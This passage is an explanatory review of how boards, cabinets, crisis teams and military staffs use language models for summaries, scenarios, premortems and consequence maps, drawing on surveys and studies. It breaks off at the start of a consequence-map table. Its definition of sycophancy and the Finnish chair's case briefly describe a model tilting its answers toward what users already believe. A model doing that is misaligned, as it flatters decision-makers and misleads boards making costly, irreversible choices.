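# Language models as decision support for boards and crisis teams

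## What do boards and crisis teams use language models for?

A governance body is a small group with formal authority over an organisation or a public matter, such as a company's board of directors, a national cabinet or an emergency committee. Members of these bodies have begun to consult language models, which are AI systems such as Claude, GPT or Gemini that produce text in reply to text. They mostly ask for help with paperwork, but some also ask for possible futures to plan against, reasons a plan might fail, or arguments against an option that everyone in the room likes. It is fairly easy to count the members who do this but much harder to find out whether their decisions improve, partly because of the kind of decisions they make.

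### Why the decisions are hard

Managers run a company, while its board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest commitments and oversees the rest. According to *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025), directors may usually rely on what management tells them unless they see warning signs, and they know less than the people they supervise, sometimes much less, because they take no part in daily operations. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) treats this as a structural weakness, since nearly all of a board's operational data comes from the executives whose work it judges. Non-executive directors, who hold no management post, also work part-time. They typically meet a few times a year and often sit on several boards, according to *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, an article in INSEAD Knowledge, which the business school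 INSEAD publishes.

A board may buy a large competitor once in a decade, and it cannot easily undo the purchase. The results take years to appear, and they also depend on interest rates, luck and what the next chief executive does. Directors therefore get very little of the quick feedback that makes weather forecasters good at forecasting. The same delay makes any decision aid hard to assess. A board that consults a language model about an acquisition this year will wait years to learn how the deal turned out, and it will never know what it would have chosen without the model.

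A crisis team is a governance body, or a group advising one, that must decide within minutes to days on incomplete information. In the first hours of a flood or a cyberattack, it has contradictory reports, and waiting has consequences. The time available affects what a model can safely contribute. A board weighing an acquisition can send the papers back, hire an outside adviser and meet again in three weeks, so its directors have time to check a model's output against the source documents. A crisis team may want a model because time is short, but the same time pressure makes it harder to check the output.

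### The exercises, and how the help can go wrong

Scenarios, premortems and consequence maps are older than language models, but a model can now write a first draft of any of them in about a minute. Suppose a board is thinking of buying a competitor. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, such as the competitor's largest customer leaving six months after the deal closes. The board uses it to test the plan, without predicting that it will happen. In a premortem, the group assumes that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons why. A consequence map is a diagram or list that traces a decision's direct effects, then the effects of those effects. For example, the merged firm closes a plant, and the plant's engineers go to work for a rival.

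Four more terms describe ways the help can go wrong. Anchoring occurs when the first figure or answer people see influences their later judgement. If the model first values the competitor at £400 million, the board may end up near that figure even after finding reasons to doubt it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tilt its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, or when one's own judgement would have been better. Laundering means using a model's output to make a decision already taken look independently examined. This can happen even when the model makes no mistake. For example, a chief executive who has settled on the deal can ask for an assessment, get a competent one and attach it to the board papers.

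### Four roles for a model

A model can summarise papers, generate material for discussion, steer the discussion, or recommend a decision and even vote on it.

**Summarising** means condensing the board book, the packet of papers that directors receive before a meeting, along with related tasks such as drafting minutes. This may well be the least risky of the four uses, but a hurried director won't see what the summary left out. The summary also still gives management's account, because it is based on management's papers. One chair in INSEAD's research asked how AI could make a board more independent of management if management had supplied all its data. Larcker and colleagues expect AI to narrow the gap in knowledge between directors and managers, but they have in mind directors searching company data and public information themselves, which goes well beyond reading a shorter board book.

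**Generating material** covers questions, scenarios, premortem lists and counter-arguments. INSEAD Knowledge gives two examples, with names changed. Alexander, a Swiss chair, runs his board papers through ChatGPT to get questions and options for discussion. Gerhard, an Austrian chair, asked a language model to simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition. The scenarios helped his board decide that the deal exceeded its appetite for risk, and management has included scenario analysis in its proposals ever since. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that one chief executive has AI play an activist investor, and that a director at an acquisitive company asks it to argue against every deal. The model then acts as a devil's advocate, meaning a person or model assigned to argue against the option a group favours. The head of Diligent, which sells board software, told Birchall that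 this spares directors "awkward" arguments with each other. However, boards may benefit from having those arguments.

In **steering**, a facilitator model guides a group's discussion without recommending an answer. It might point out an unexamined assumption or a director who hasn't spoken. Few cases are documented. A Swiss industrial firm in INSEAD's research uses AI to monitor speaking time, tone and participation. One tool recommended less airtime for one director and more for others, and warned against loaded phrases such as "no-brainer". Researchers have also brought AI into executive meetings at the Austrian company Giesswein.

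**Recommending** begins when someone asks the model what to do, or whether the board got it right. Juho, a Finnish chair, had ChatGPT review the outcomes of a two-day strategy retreat. Its recommendations mirrored the board's own, and the board came away more confident. INSEAD Knowledge counts this as a success, but agreement is also what a sycophantic model would produce once it had the board's conclusions in front of it. The case of Catherine, a Dutch chair, is more persuasive. She had Claude 3.7 Sonnet re-examine four board conclusions; it confirmed three, and the board went back to debate the fourth. (Anthropic released that model in February 2025, months after INSEAD's focus groups ended, so this story must have reached the researchers later.)

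A few organisations have given AI systems a formal role in the boardroom. In 2014 the investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm a vote on investments, though in practice the firm used it to analyse data quickly, and it was not a language model in today's sense. In 2024 International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, appointed an AI "board observer" called Aiden Insight, which has no vote but whose contributions are recorded in the minutes. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has an AI director with a vote. Such appointments remain rare. Bana and Julka note that in most jurisdictions directors must be natural persons.

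The roles overlap. If a model produces five scenarios and ranks them by likelihood, its output is close to a recommendation, even if the user didn't ask for one.

### Lloyds Banking Group's board agent

The best-known case in a large company is at Lloyds, a British bank, which in April 2026 became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent for board work. Board Intelligence, a firm that sells software and advice to boards, supplied the system. According to Retail Banker International, executives and directors use it to review confidential material, prepare for meetings and look for bias in decisions, and its training covers cybersecurity, sustainability, financial analysis and acquisitions. Quinn reports in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First* that it runs in a controlled environment with strict limits on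 access.

Lloyds described its use of AI more modestly than the coverage did. Its corporate governance director said the bank was "trialling" AI tools to prepare better for discussions, through faster analysis and a wider range of perspectives. For now the main users are executives preparing for meetings, and the board is supposed to test these executives' proposals. A year earlier, Larcker and colleagues foresaw managers asking a model for the greatest weaknesses in a proposal and arriving with answers ready. This preparation may improve the proposal, but it may also just make it harder to challenge.

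Board Intelligence's chief executive, Pippa Begg, has said that at a later stage the agent could interrupt a live meeting to warn directors that they were falling into a trap, though she calls giving AI a formal vote a "dangerous leap". Lloyds credits generative AI with £50 million of value in 2025, but that figure covers the whole bank. No public account of the pilot includes a measure of whether board decisions have changed.

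### How common is it?

Between June and September 2024, INSEAD researchers spoke with more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads, from companies including Nestlé, Novo Nordisk and Shell. Some had used AI for personal tasks, but very few had used it in their board work, so Alexander, Gerhard and the others were exceptions. The researchers, who think boards should use AI more in their work, picked them out as promising. INSEAD also sells a course on AI for boards, which the web article advertises. *How Pioneering Boards Are Using AI*, the journal article from the same project, describes focus groups across Europe, Asia and North America.

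The 2026 surveys appear to contradict each other. In *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026), 82% of 104 directors of US public companies had used generative AI in their board work in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025. In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), which had 531 respondents in various governance jobs, the figure for directors is 92%. But in Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), 71% of public-company respondents did not know whether their board or its committees had used AI for any meeting-related activity in the past six months, and 72% did not know whether they had used it for oversight work such as risk or strategy.

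These figures could all be right. Deloitte ran its survey in March and April 2026 with the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association. The respondents came from 92 public and 14 private companies and were mostly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, who organise board meetings. Nolen surveyed directors, who know about their own use of AI but may not have told the corporate secretary. They may have had reason not to, since 47% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey do not expressly support AI in board work. The questions also differ in breadth. Nolen's survey counts reading up on unfamiliar technical topics as board work, and 68% of risk committee members and 44% of other directors had used AI for this.

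The firms behind the surveys also have a commercial interest in the results. Diligent, whose research institute was a partner in the survey that Nolen reports, sells board software, as does OnBoard. A high figure for unsupervised use of consumer chatbots helps such companies sell secure alternatives, and OnBoard presents its results as a case for one. That interest doesn't show that the figures are false, but the exact percentages are weak evidence.

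The surveys agree more closely on what directors do with the models. OnBoard found that, among directors who use AI, 54% summarise board books or other documents, 53% write or tidy minutes, and 33% anticipate questions and prepare responses. When OnBoard asked all its respondents where AI had helped their board, half cited faster preparation of materials, 14% better scenario planning and 7% stronger risk identification and oversight. *Society Members Speak! Board Use of AI* (Morrison, 2026), a summary by one of the Deloitte survey's authors, lists scenario analysis among the most common oversight uses that respondents knew of, but the figure was only 9% at large companies and 9% at mid-sized ones, or about five people in total.

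Board Intelligence's survey is the easiest to misread. Pantelides (2026), in *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*, reports that 84% of directors said their boards had discussed which decisions should remain human-led and which AI-led. The sample was 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in the UK, the US, the Nordic countries and the Middle East, at organisations with revenues above £50 million. These discussions don't show that boards used a model. Chandler (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, gives a headline figure of 98% by adding the 49% actively discussing the matter, the 34% who had discussed it without proposing changes and the 15% who had left it to management. Chandler also describes the 49% as having reached the implementation stage. Birchall describes the same 49% as reviewing which decisions humans should keep making,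 and such a review could end with humans keeping all of them. Board Intelligence has a product to sell in this area, and Governance Intelligence's *Boards forced to rethink decision-making in the AI era, effectiveness index shows* (2026) notes that the firm's report offers AI as a remedy for many of the weaknesses it found.

### Ministers and military staffs

There are no comparable surveys of ministers, so the evidence comes from interviews, disclosures and official announcements. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in 2025 that he often uses ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a "second opinion", asking what others have done and whether his government should think the opposite. Min (2025), in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, also reports that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why British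 businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records a refusal to release his full history, and the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025) reports that the magazine New Scientist obtained records only after an initial refusal. Neither case shows whether a chatbot's answer changed a policy.

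The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in public. In June 2025, its prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026 (The National, 2025). In September 2026, the cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, 32 specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject the cabinet considers and present recommendations. The only evidence of how the advisor works is the government's own description, which includes no example of advice that ministers took or rejected.

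Military staffs are the closest equivalent to crisis teams, and their most widely used system is the Maven Smart System. All US combatant commands use it for intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. But Maven combines many data sources and several kinds of AI, so its wide use does not show how often a commander's staff asks a language model for options.

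Two smaller US Army projects are more relevant. The Army's research laboratory has built COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action, the alternative plans a staff puts before its commander. It is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. The Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that 32 students at the college tested courses of action in an AI-enabled wargame and completed nine full turns in a single-day scenario. Because one project is an experiment and the other was a class, neither shows how a staff uses a model during real events.

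Officers writing about planning teams in War on the Rocks report as their first lesson that language models are most obviously valuable in divergent thinking, the stage at which a group produces many options before narrowing them down. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned Microsoft Copilot about military uses and assessed its answers. They judged summarising and drafting the most practicable uses. When they pressed Copilot, its output rated language models as better suited to long-term analysis than to situations that call for immediate judgement. That version of Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, and models have since become far more capable, but a crisis team still needs time to read a model's output and decide whether to believe it.

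## Do scenarios written with a language model widen the range of futures considered?

Scenario planning is slow when people do all the writing, which is the main reason to use a language model. If a board gets a first draft in a minute instead of waiting months for a report, it could consider more futures. But the model could also produce several fluent scenarios that all describe essentially the same future.

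### How the method works

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In the early 1970s its planners wrote a set of scenarios, including one in which oil producers restricted supply, so its leaders had already thought through a disruption when the 1973 embargo began. Today, according to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a small group of experts usually meets for a workshop and writes three to five narratives. Each narrative should be plausible, meaning only that it could happen, as well as internally consistent, relevant to the decision and at odds with what the organisation expects. The scenarios should also differ from each other in structure rather than vary a single base case.

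For example, the board of a coastal water utility might have to decide whether to build a desalination plant that would run for 40 years. It starts with a focal question, which should be about the decision ("how much new supply should we commit to now?") rather than the world in general ("what is the future of water?"). Then it lists the driving forces, meaning anything that could change the answer, such as rainfall, population, electricity prices, leaks, the regulator's limits on river water and the plans of large customers. Some of these are fairly predictable, and some don't matter much. The ones that matter a lot and that nobody can predict are the critical uncertainties.

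A water utility's board might pick two uncertainties: whether the regulator will cut the amount of water the utility can take from the river, and whether a chip factory that uses a fifth of the region's water will close. Combining the two possible outcomes of each gives a grid of four futures, and someone writes a narrative of how the region reached each one.

| | The regulator cuts the river allowance | The river allowance stays as it is |
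|---|---|---|
| **The factory stays** | The plant runs most of the year | The plant runs in droughts |
| **The factory closes** | The plant runs in droughts | The plant stands idle, and customers pay for it anyway |

The last step is to test the plan in every cell. A full-size plant looks wise in the top left and like an expensive mistake in the bottom right. A plant built in two stages, with the second delayed until the factory's owner commits to staying, is tolerable in all four. The board can now see how heavily the original plan depended on one customer, though it still doesn't know what will happen.

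### What scenarios do to judgement without AI

Companies have used scenario planning for half a century, but the experimental evidence for it is thin. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found three experiments, all on students, when they reviewed the literature for *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Two of these measured confidence and had opposite results. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study, MBA students became less sure of their estimates of things like market share after using scenarios, as shown by the wider ranges they gave. In Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 study, psychology undergraduates who read scenarios became more confident in their long-range forecasts than a control group.

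The remaining experiment, in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), had the most favourable results. Among 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same problem is worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

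Phadnis and colleagues then ran three field studies of their own, which come closest to the water board's problem. Transport executives, planners and other experts judged real infrastructure investments over a 30-year horizon, before and after a one-day scenario workshop at an American public agency. At an ocean port, the experts' average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it, although about 70% of the individual judgements changed. When experts changed their judgements after working with a single scenario, they tended to follow that scenario. Of the changed judgements, 63% became more favourable where the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and 69% became less favourable where it had found the investment wasteful. Experts who were certain at the start changed their minds about half as often as the rest.

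In the third study, 27 experts at a federal agency chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The share of their choices that went to the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards. This may be the most useful result in the literature for a board about to commit to a 40-year plant. But the study had no control group, the experts were not accountable for their recommendations, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

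There is also some laboratory evidence that analysing several scenarios can help people change course. In the business simulation used in *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), players had to abandon a strategy that had worked earlier. Analysing scenarios helped by making them believe in the new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing.

Scenarios can move expert opinion about a particular investment, and the direction depends on which scenarios the experts read. If a model writes four futures for the water board and drought worsens in all of them, the plant will look better than it should. This could happen even if all four were well written and plausible.

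### Where the model comes in

The most explicit published method is the OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, from December 2023. Two foresight practitioners wrote it after preparing for strategy meetings when they had "minutes, not weeks" to produce scenarios. Working without the model, they first decided what the exercise was for, then mapped their own organisation, the players it deals with directly and the outside forces it cannot control. This took about half their time. They then gave the model seven prompts, correcting each answer before moving on.

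The first prompt produces that map. For the water utility, the direct players would include the regulator and the chip factory, and the outside forces would include rainfall and energy prices. In the second prompt, the user asks for the organisation's most important objectives, mainly to check that the model describes the organisation accurately. The third covers how the direct players could change in ways that would disrupt those objectives, and the fourth covers the most surprising and impactful political, economic, technological, social or environmental changes in the wider world. In response to the fifth, the model combines these changes into four contrasting stories, each with a catchy name. The sixth is for two questions that each story raises for today's strategy, and the seventh is for a table of the results, with rows for opportunities, threats and changes to the organisation's activities.

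Unlike the workshop method, this sequence has no step between the fourth and fifth prompts where someone chooses the critical uncertainties. The model is asked for "contrasting" stories and determines how they differ, so the board may never notice which dimension the set leaves out. The step is easy to restore by having the directors pick two uncertainties and the model write one narrative for each cell of the resulting matrix. This takes longer, but it leaves the most consequential choice with the directors, who are accountable for the plant.

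The brief matters at least as much. Suppose the utility's staff write a two-line first prompt saying what the company does and what it wants to build. The model can then draw on little except what people generally write about water, and its four stories may well be a long drought, a leap in green technology, a budget squeeze and a public backlash. All four are plausible, but they would fit almost any coastal utility in the world. The chip factory is missing because the facts about it are in a supply contract and in the heads of a few managers. A current model could probably find the problem if someone gave it the contract. The generic draft is therefore partly the fault of the people who wrote the brief, and a board with no time to write a good brief should expect less useful scenarios.

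The OECD paper calls the result "fast-food foresight", suitable for informal discussion among critical colleagues but not for official publication without a thorough review. Its recipe is meant for experienced futurists, because "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you". Models have improved enormously since 2023, and the remark about thinking holds up less well now than the paper's other cautions. Still, the warning applies directly to a crisis team with no foresight specialist.

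### More material, or more variety?

Studies of AI-assisted workshops have mostly measured how much material the group produced. The number of scenarios is a poor measure of their range, because ten similar scenarios can cover a narrower range of outcomes than two very different ones. Even a varied set may not change the decision, since a board can read it and still build a plant it had already planned.

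Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, compared four-hour workshops at three Taiwanese firms. Ten managers at one firm worked with whiteboards and sticky notes. Twenty-two managers at the other two used an assistant built on Google's Gemini, which structured the brainstorming and drafted the narratives. The workshops with AI produced an average of 25.5 driving forces, compared with 14 without it, and 12.5 strategic options, compared with 7. Every workshop ended with three scenarios. The managers with AI also rated the process a more efficient use of their time (4.41 compared with 3.40), though all the workshops were the same length.

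Those are large differences, but they compare two workshops with one. Anything else that set the firm without AI apart, such as its industry or an unproductive session, would look like an effect of the model. Wu reports p-values of 0.055 for the driving forces and 0.088 for the options, but the test statistics printed beside them correspond to about 0.15 and 0.20, so chance could plausibly explain the differences. Wu also reports that the managers with AI were significantly more satisfied with the insights (p = 0.040), but the published means and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.10. Nobody assessed how much the three scenarios in each workshop differed from one another. The extra driving forces may have made the scenarios richer, or the groups may have dropped most of those forces when they wrote only three scenarios.

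*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop on the future of recycling with ten managers from the municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden. The workshop used a morphological box, a table that lists several themes and the directions each could take. Picking one direction per theme defines a scenario. Two groups chose directions, a facilitator turned their choices into prompts, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the drafts. The researchers had prepared two other scenarios the same way in advance.

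The researchers found the two new scenarios "somewhat similar in style and semantics" and attributed this to similar inputs. The inputs were indeed similar. The seven themes in the published box allow 288 combinations, but the two groups of managers chose the same direction on four of the themes. Both imagined complex products, more reuse, widespread digital tracking and as much recycling as possible. They differed on sorting, on who manages the waste and on energy. The managers' choices had therefore narrowed the range before the model wrote anything, and neither new scenario tested the company against a future in which most material is still burned for energy, although the box included that option.

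The model did little to widen the range of futures. In the versions that Persson and colleagues print, the text mostly turns the list of trends into sentences. It mentions no specific company, law or event, and it describes 2045 without explaining how the world got there. ChatGPT 3.5 was weak by today's standards, and a current model would write something much more specific from the same list. The drafts were useful in a way the researchers hadn't planned, because they presented certain trends as good news when some managers had considered them bad, and this started an argument about what the trends meant.

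Persson and colleagues worry that a model trained on existing text projects the past into the future, and they cite 2026 research suggesting that heavy use of language models may make people's thinking more alike. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) make the related argument that differences between people feed a group's creativity in a way models cannot reproduce. A board would want to know whether consulting a second model, or running the first one again, would give it a different set of futures. Testing this would require giving several models the same brief many times and counting the distinct outcomes. The Borås workshop used only ChatGPT and the Taiwanese firms only Gemini, so neither study can answer the question. Neither study included a blind comparison of model-written scenarios with an expert's, either.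 The claims that model-written scenarios are generic and that they are as good as an expert's each rest on a plausible mechanism and a few examples.

People produce lopsided sets of scenarios too. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the government drew from them. They propose choosing three yes-or-no dimensions in advance, such as whether someone intended the harm, and collecting a scenario for each of the eight combinations. The set can still omit something important, but anyone can see which dimensions its makers varied.

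Abdelwahed and colleagues go further by automating the search. In their system, two scenarios count as different only if they end differently on the drivers that the analyst chose. The analyst writes down which events are possible, what each requires and what each changes. A logic program, not a language model, then finds every ending that a limited number of events can reach. Their test on conflict among six countries had 15 pairs that could each be at war or at peace, giving 32,768 combinations in theory. Starting from the situation in January 2021, five events could lead to eight of those combinations. Each of the three wars that broke out between those countries over the next five years appeared in the ending of at least one scenario. The researchers built the system after those wars had started, so hindsight may have influenced which events they allowed. In a second test, on shipping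 through the Suez Canal, the scenarios included the 2021 blockage and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

For the water board, the definition is probably more useful than the software. Directors can note how each model-written scenario ends for the two or three things that matter most to the plant, then cross out the duplicates. For example, if the factory stays in six scenarios, those six cover only one outcome for the factory.

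### Do people feel that the scenarios are theirs?

Foresight specialists have long argued that leaders ignore scenarios they had no part in making. Usually participants supply some trends, experts write the scenarios, and the finished text arrives weeks later. Persson and colleagues hoped that a language model would involve managers more, since they could choose what went into the scenarios in the morning and discuss the result the same day.

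Six of the ten participants answered the follow-up survey. They tended to agree that creating a scenario made them feel ownership of it and that ChatGPT added value. Half thought that a scenario they had helped create captured the future best, which suggests that they weren't simply favouring their own work. They remembered their own scenarios slightly better than the others (3.8 against 3.4). With six replies and no group that wrote its scenarios by hand, these figures can't show whether the model helped or hurt. The managers listened to a presentation while the facilitator prompted ChatGPT, so they contributed more to choosing the trends than to writing the scenarios. Persson and colleagues concede that they had partly replaced one black box, the expert, with another.

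A board could easily end up less involved than this. If the company secretary runs seven prompts the night before the meeting, the directors receive four polished stories that they did not help write, just as they would from a consultant. According to the OECD paper, scenarios written by people have a particular value when writing them gets a group to reflect.

Some groups will resist scenarios however they are written, and a faster first draft from a language model won't help them. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares an exercise that succeeded with one that failed, and links the failure to strategic inertia, in which managers shore up a failing strategy, put off a dilemma or shift responsibility to others. It suggests interviewing participants beforehand to find out how receptive the organisation is.

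### From scenarios to decisions

Two companies have described using AI-assisted scenarios in their strategy work. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, starts from the "ghost scenario", the future that senior people already assume, often without saying so, when they approve a strategy. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 such assumptions. Twenty senior staff worked on eight of them over two days in March 2024. A month later the team had about six futures, some of which it discarded as too similar or irrelevant. In one of the six, efforts against climate change failed and the company's crops suffered. Fazer had mostly thought of climate change as a matter of cutting its own emissions, and this scenario turned its attention to its supply of raw materials.

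Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, did something similar in early 2025, in time for a draft strategy due to reach its board in May. Its staff used language models to find sources on 15 topics, then read the sources themselves. In a workshop, people from across the business and a few outsiders took cards stating opposite outcomes, such as AI creating skilled jobs or AI displacing workers, and worked out chains of events leading to 2040. A model then wrote up the results as vivid narratives, which the team also turned into three-minute videos for the executives.

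Ramirez and colleagues estimate that the models halved the time needed to produce the narratives and videos at Fazer and cut it by 40% at Unum. Two of the four authors work at these companies, and nobody ran the same exercise without AI for comparison. In both cases people identified the assumptions and decided which ones to challenge. The models helped with research before the scenarios took shape and with presenting them afterwards. If Fazer's managers came to consider a wider range of futures, much of the reason is the ghost scenario, an idea a board could use without AI.

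The best-documented effect on decisions comes from a different technique, simulating a crowd in which a language model decides what each person does and says. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent 16 months building such a simulation with a university's emergency preparedness team. They began with 100 simulated students reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The team was sceptical because it couldn't check the simulated rumours against real ones, so the researchers switched to the evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, which they could watch.

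Mistakes in the early simulations led experienced staff to raise points that had not come up in earlier interviews. When 500 simulated students left the stadium at the same speed, one team member immediately asked about people with disabilities. Another pointed out that each graduate would have perhaps two relatives in the audience. At the real ceremony in May 2025, more than half of those present were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. A mediocre scenario could help a board in a similar way if someone asks what is missing from it.

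The final version had about 13,000 simulated people. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 handled their decisions and messages, and ordinary rules governed their movement. Once the simulation of a routine departure matched what the team saw every year, the staff began to trust its results for bad weather and bomb threats. They had expected moving the volunteer coordinators to help the crowd leave faster, but it made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time for 80% of the crowd to leave by 23%. A staff member then suggested a gate behind the stage, but the team dropped the idea after it performed worse in the simulation.

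Here the simulation changed what an institution does. The team adopted new training for coordinators and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency, and sent the new exit for a feasibility review. It had already shown volunteers recordings of an earlier version before the 2025 ceremony. Li and colleagues did not test whether any of this makes people safer, and they observed only a routine ceremony, without the fear of a real emergency. They also doubt that the approach would carry over easily to problems such as national security strategy, where nobody can observe a normal year first and others control the important factors. A crisis team could not build such a simulation during the crisis, but it could build one beforehand for a recurring event if it had the staff and more than a year to work on it.

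## Do AI-assisted premortems and consequence maps find risks that people miss?

Scenarios start from the outside world. A premortem works backwards from an imagined failure of the plan, and a consequence map works forwards from the decision. Both produce a list of things that could go wrong, and a language model can quickly generate a very long one.

The extra entries may well help when nobody in the room knew about a risk, because the model was trained on an enormous amount of text. They help much less when somebody knew about the risk and kept quiet, which is the problem the psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to solve.

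### Where the premortem comes from

In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published experiments on prospective hindsight, imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. People who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered it only possible. Klein cited this result in a 2007 Harvard Business Review article, and people writing about premortems have repeated the figure since.

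Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins, in *The premortem*, compares this claim with the 1989 study behind it. The 1989 researchers counted reasons but did not assess their quality, so their experiments don't support the word "correctly". Someone who lists 13 reasons instead of 10 may have spotted three more real dangers or may just have padded the list. The distinction matters more now that a model can easily supply another 50 reasons.

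In Klein's procedure, the team first learns the plan, and the leader then announces that it has failed spectacularly. (In a version from Klein's 2003 book, which the National Weather Service handout *The Pre-Mortem* reproduces, the leader pretends to see the disaster in a crystal ball.) Each member writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, including ones they wouldn't normally mention because of politeness or office politics. The members then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Finally, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan. The handout allows about an hour for this, but McDermott (2023), who works with the method at the research organisation MITRE, says it can take less than 30 minutes, which would suit some crisis teams.

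A premortem makes criticism everyone's job instead of leaving it to a devil's advocate. On a board considering buying a competitor, a director can write "the chief executive wanted this deal too much" without seeming disloyal. Collins retells Klein's example of a team building algorithms for military planners. During the premortem, someone who had been silent until then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. A model given details of the hardware might have predicted the slow laptops, but it would hardly have had information about the shortcut.

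### What later tests found

Most experiments have measured confidence in plans. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu. According to Collins, a premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

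Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan to make everyone change their passwords. Students who imagined that the plan had succeeded did not lose confidence in the same way. In a further experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no detectable difference, though a study that small could easily miss one.

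Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A board that loses confidence in a sound acquisition is judging it less accurately. Neither of these experiments could show whether the plans would have worked.

The best evidence on quality comes from a 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique had produced them. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at naming the "black swans", the rare and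 potentially catastrophic problems that planners had missed in the real case behind the exercise. The premortem probably didn't do better on every measure, since the abstract of Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that it beat brainstorming in "three of the hypothesis tests". The study is still much stronger support for premortems than the 30% figure.

Premortems may also encourage people to blame things outside their control. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it also led them to blame factors such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. A board might similarly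 list interest rates and regulators as risks but leave out its own failure to read contracts. A model has no reputation on the board to protect, so it might correct this bias, but it could just as easily reproduce it if all its information comes from management's papers.

### Tracing what a decision leads to

The futures wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn devised in 1971, is the easiest kind of consequence map to draw. The decision goes in the centre, its direct effects form a ring around it, and their own effects form the next ring. A wheel is quick, but its branches only spread outwards, so it tends to hide any effect that feeds back into an earlier one.

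A causal loop diagram shows feedback by connecting quantities with arrows. A plus sign means that two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. If the arrows form a circle with an even number of minus signs, the loop is reinforcing, so a change in any quantity feeds back and grows. With an odd number, the loop is balancing and dampens the change. Impact chains, which are common in climate risk assessment, trace the steps from a hazard such as a flood to a loss. At each step, the analyst notes who is exposed and what makes them vulnerable.

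Suppose an emergency committee is considering closing its country's main container port for two weeks because dozens of dockworkers have caught a new virus. Below is part of a consequence map for that decision, extended to third-order effects. The closest precedent for several of its links is Yantian, a port in southern China that ran far below capacity for about a month in mid-2021 after a Covid outbreak.

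| Order | Link | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
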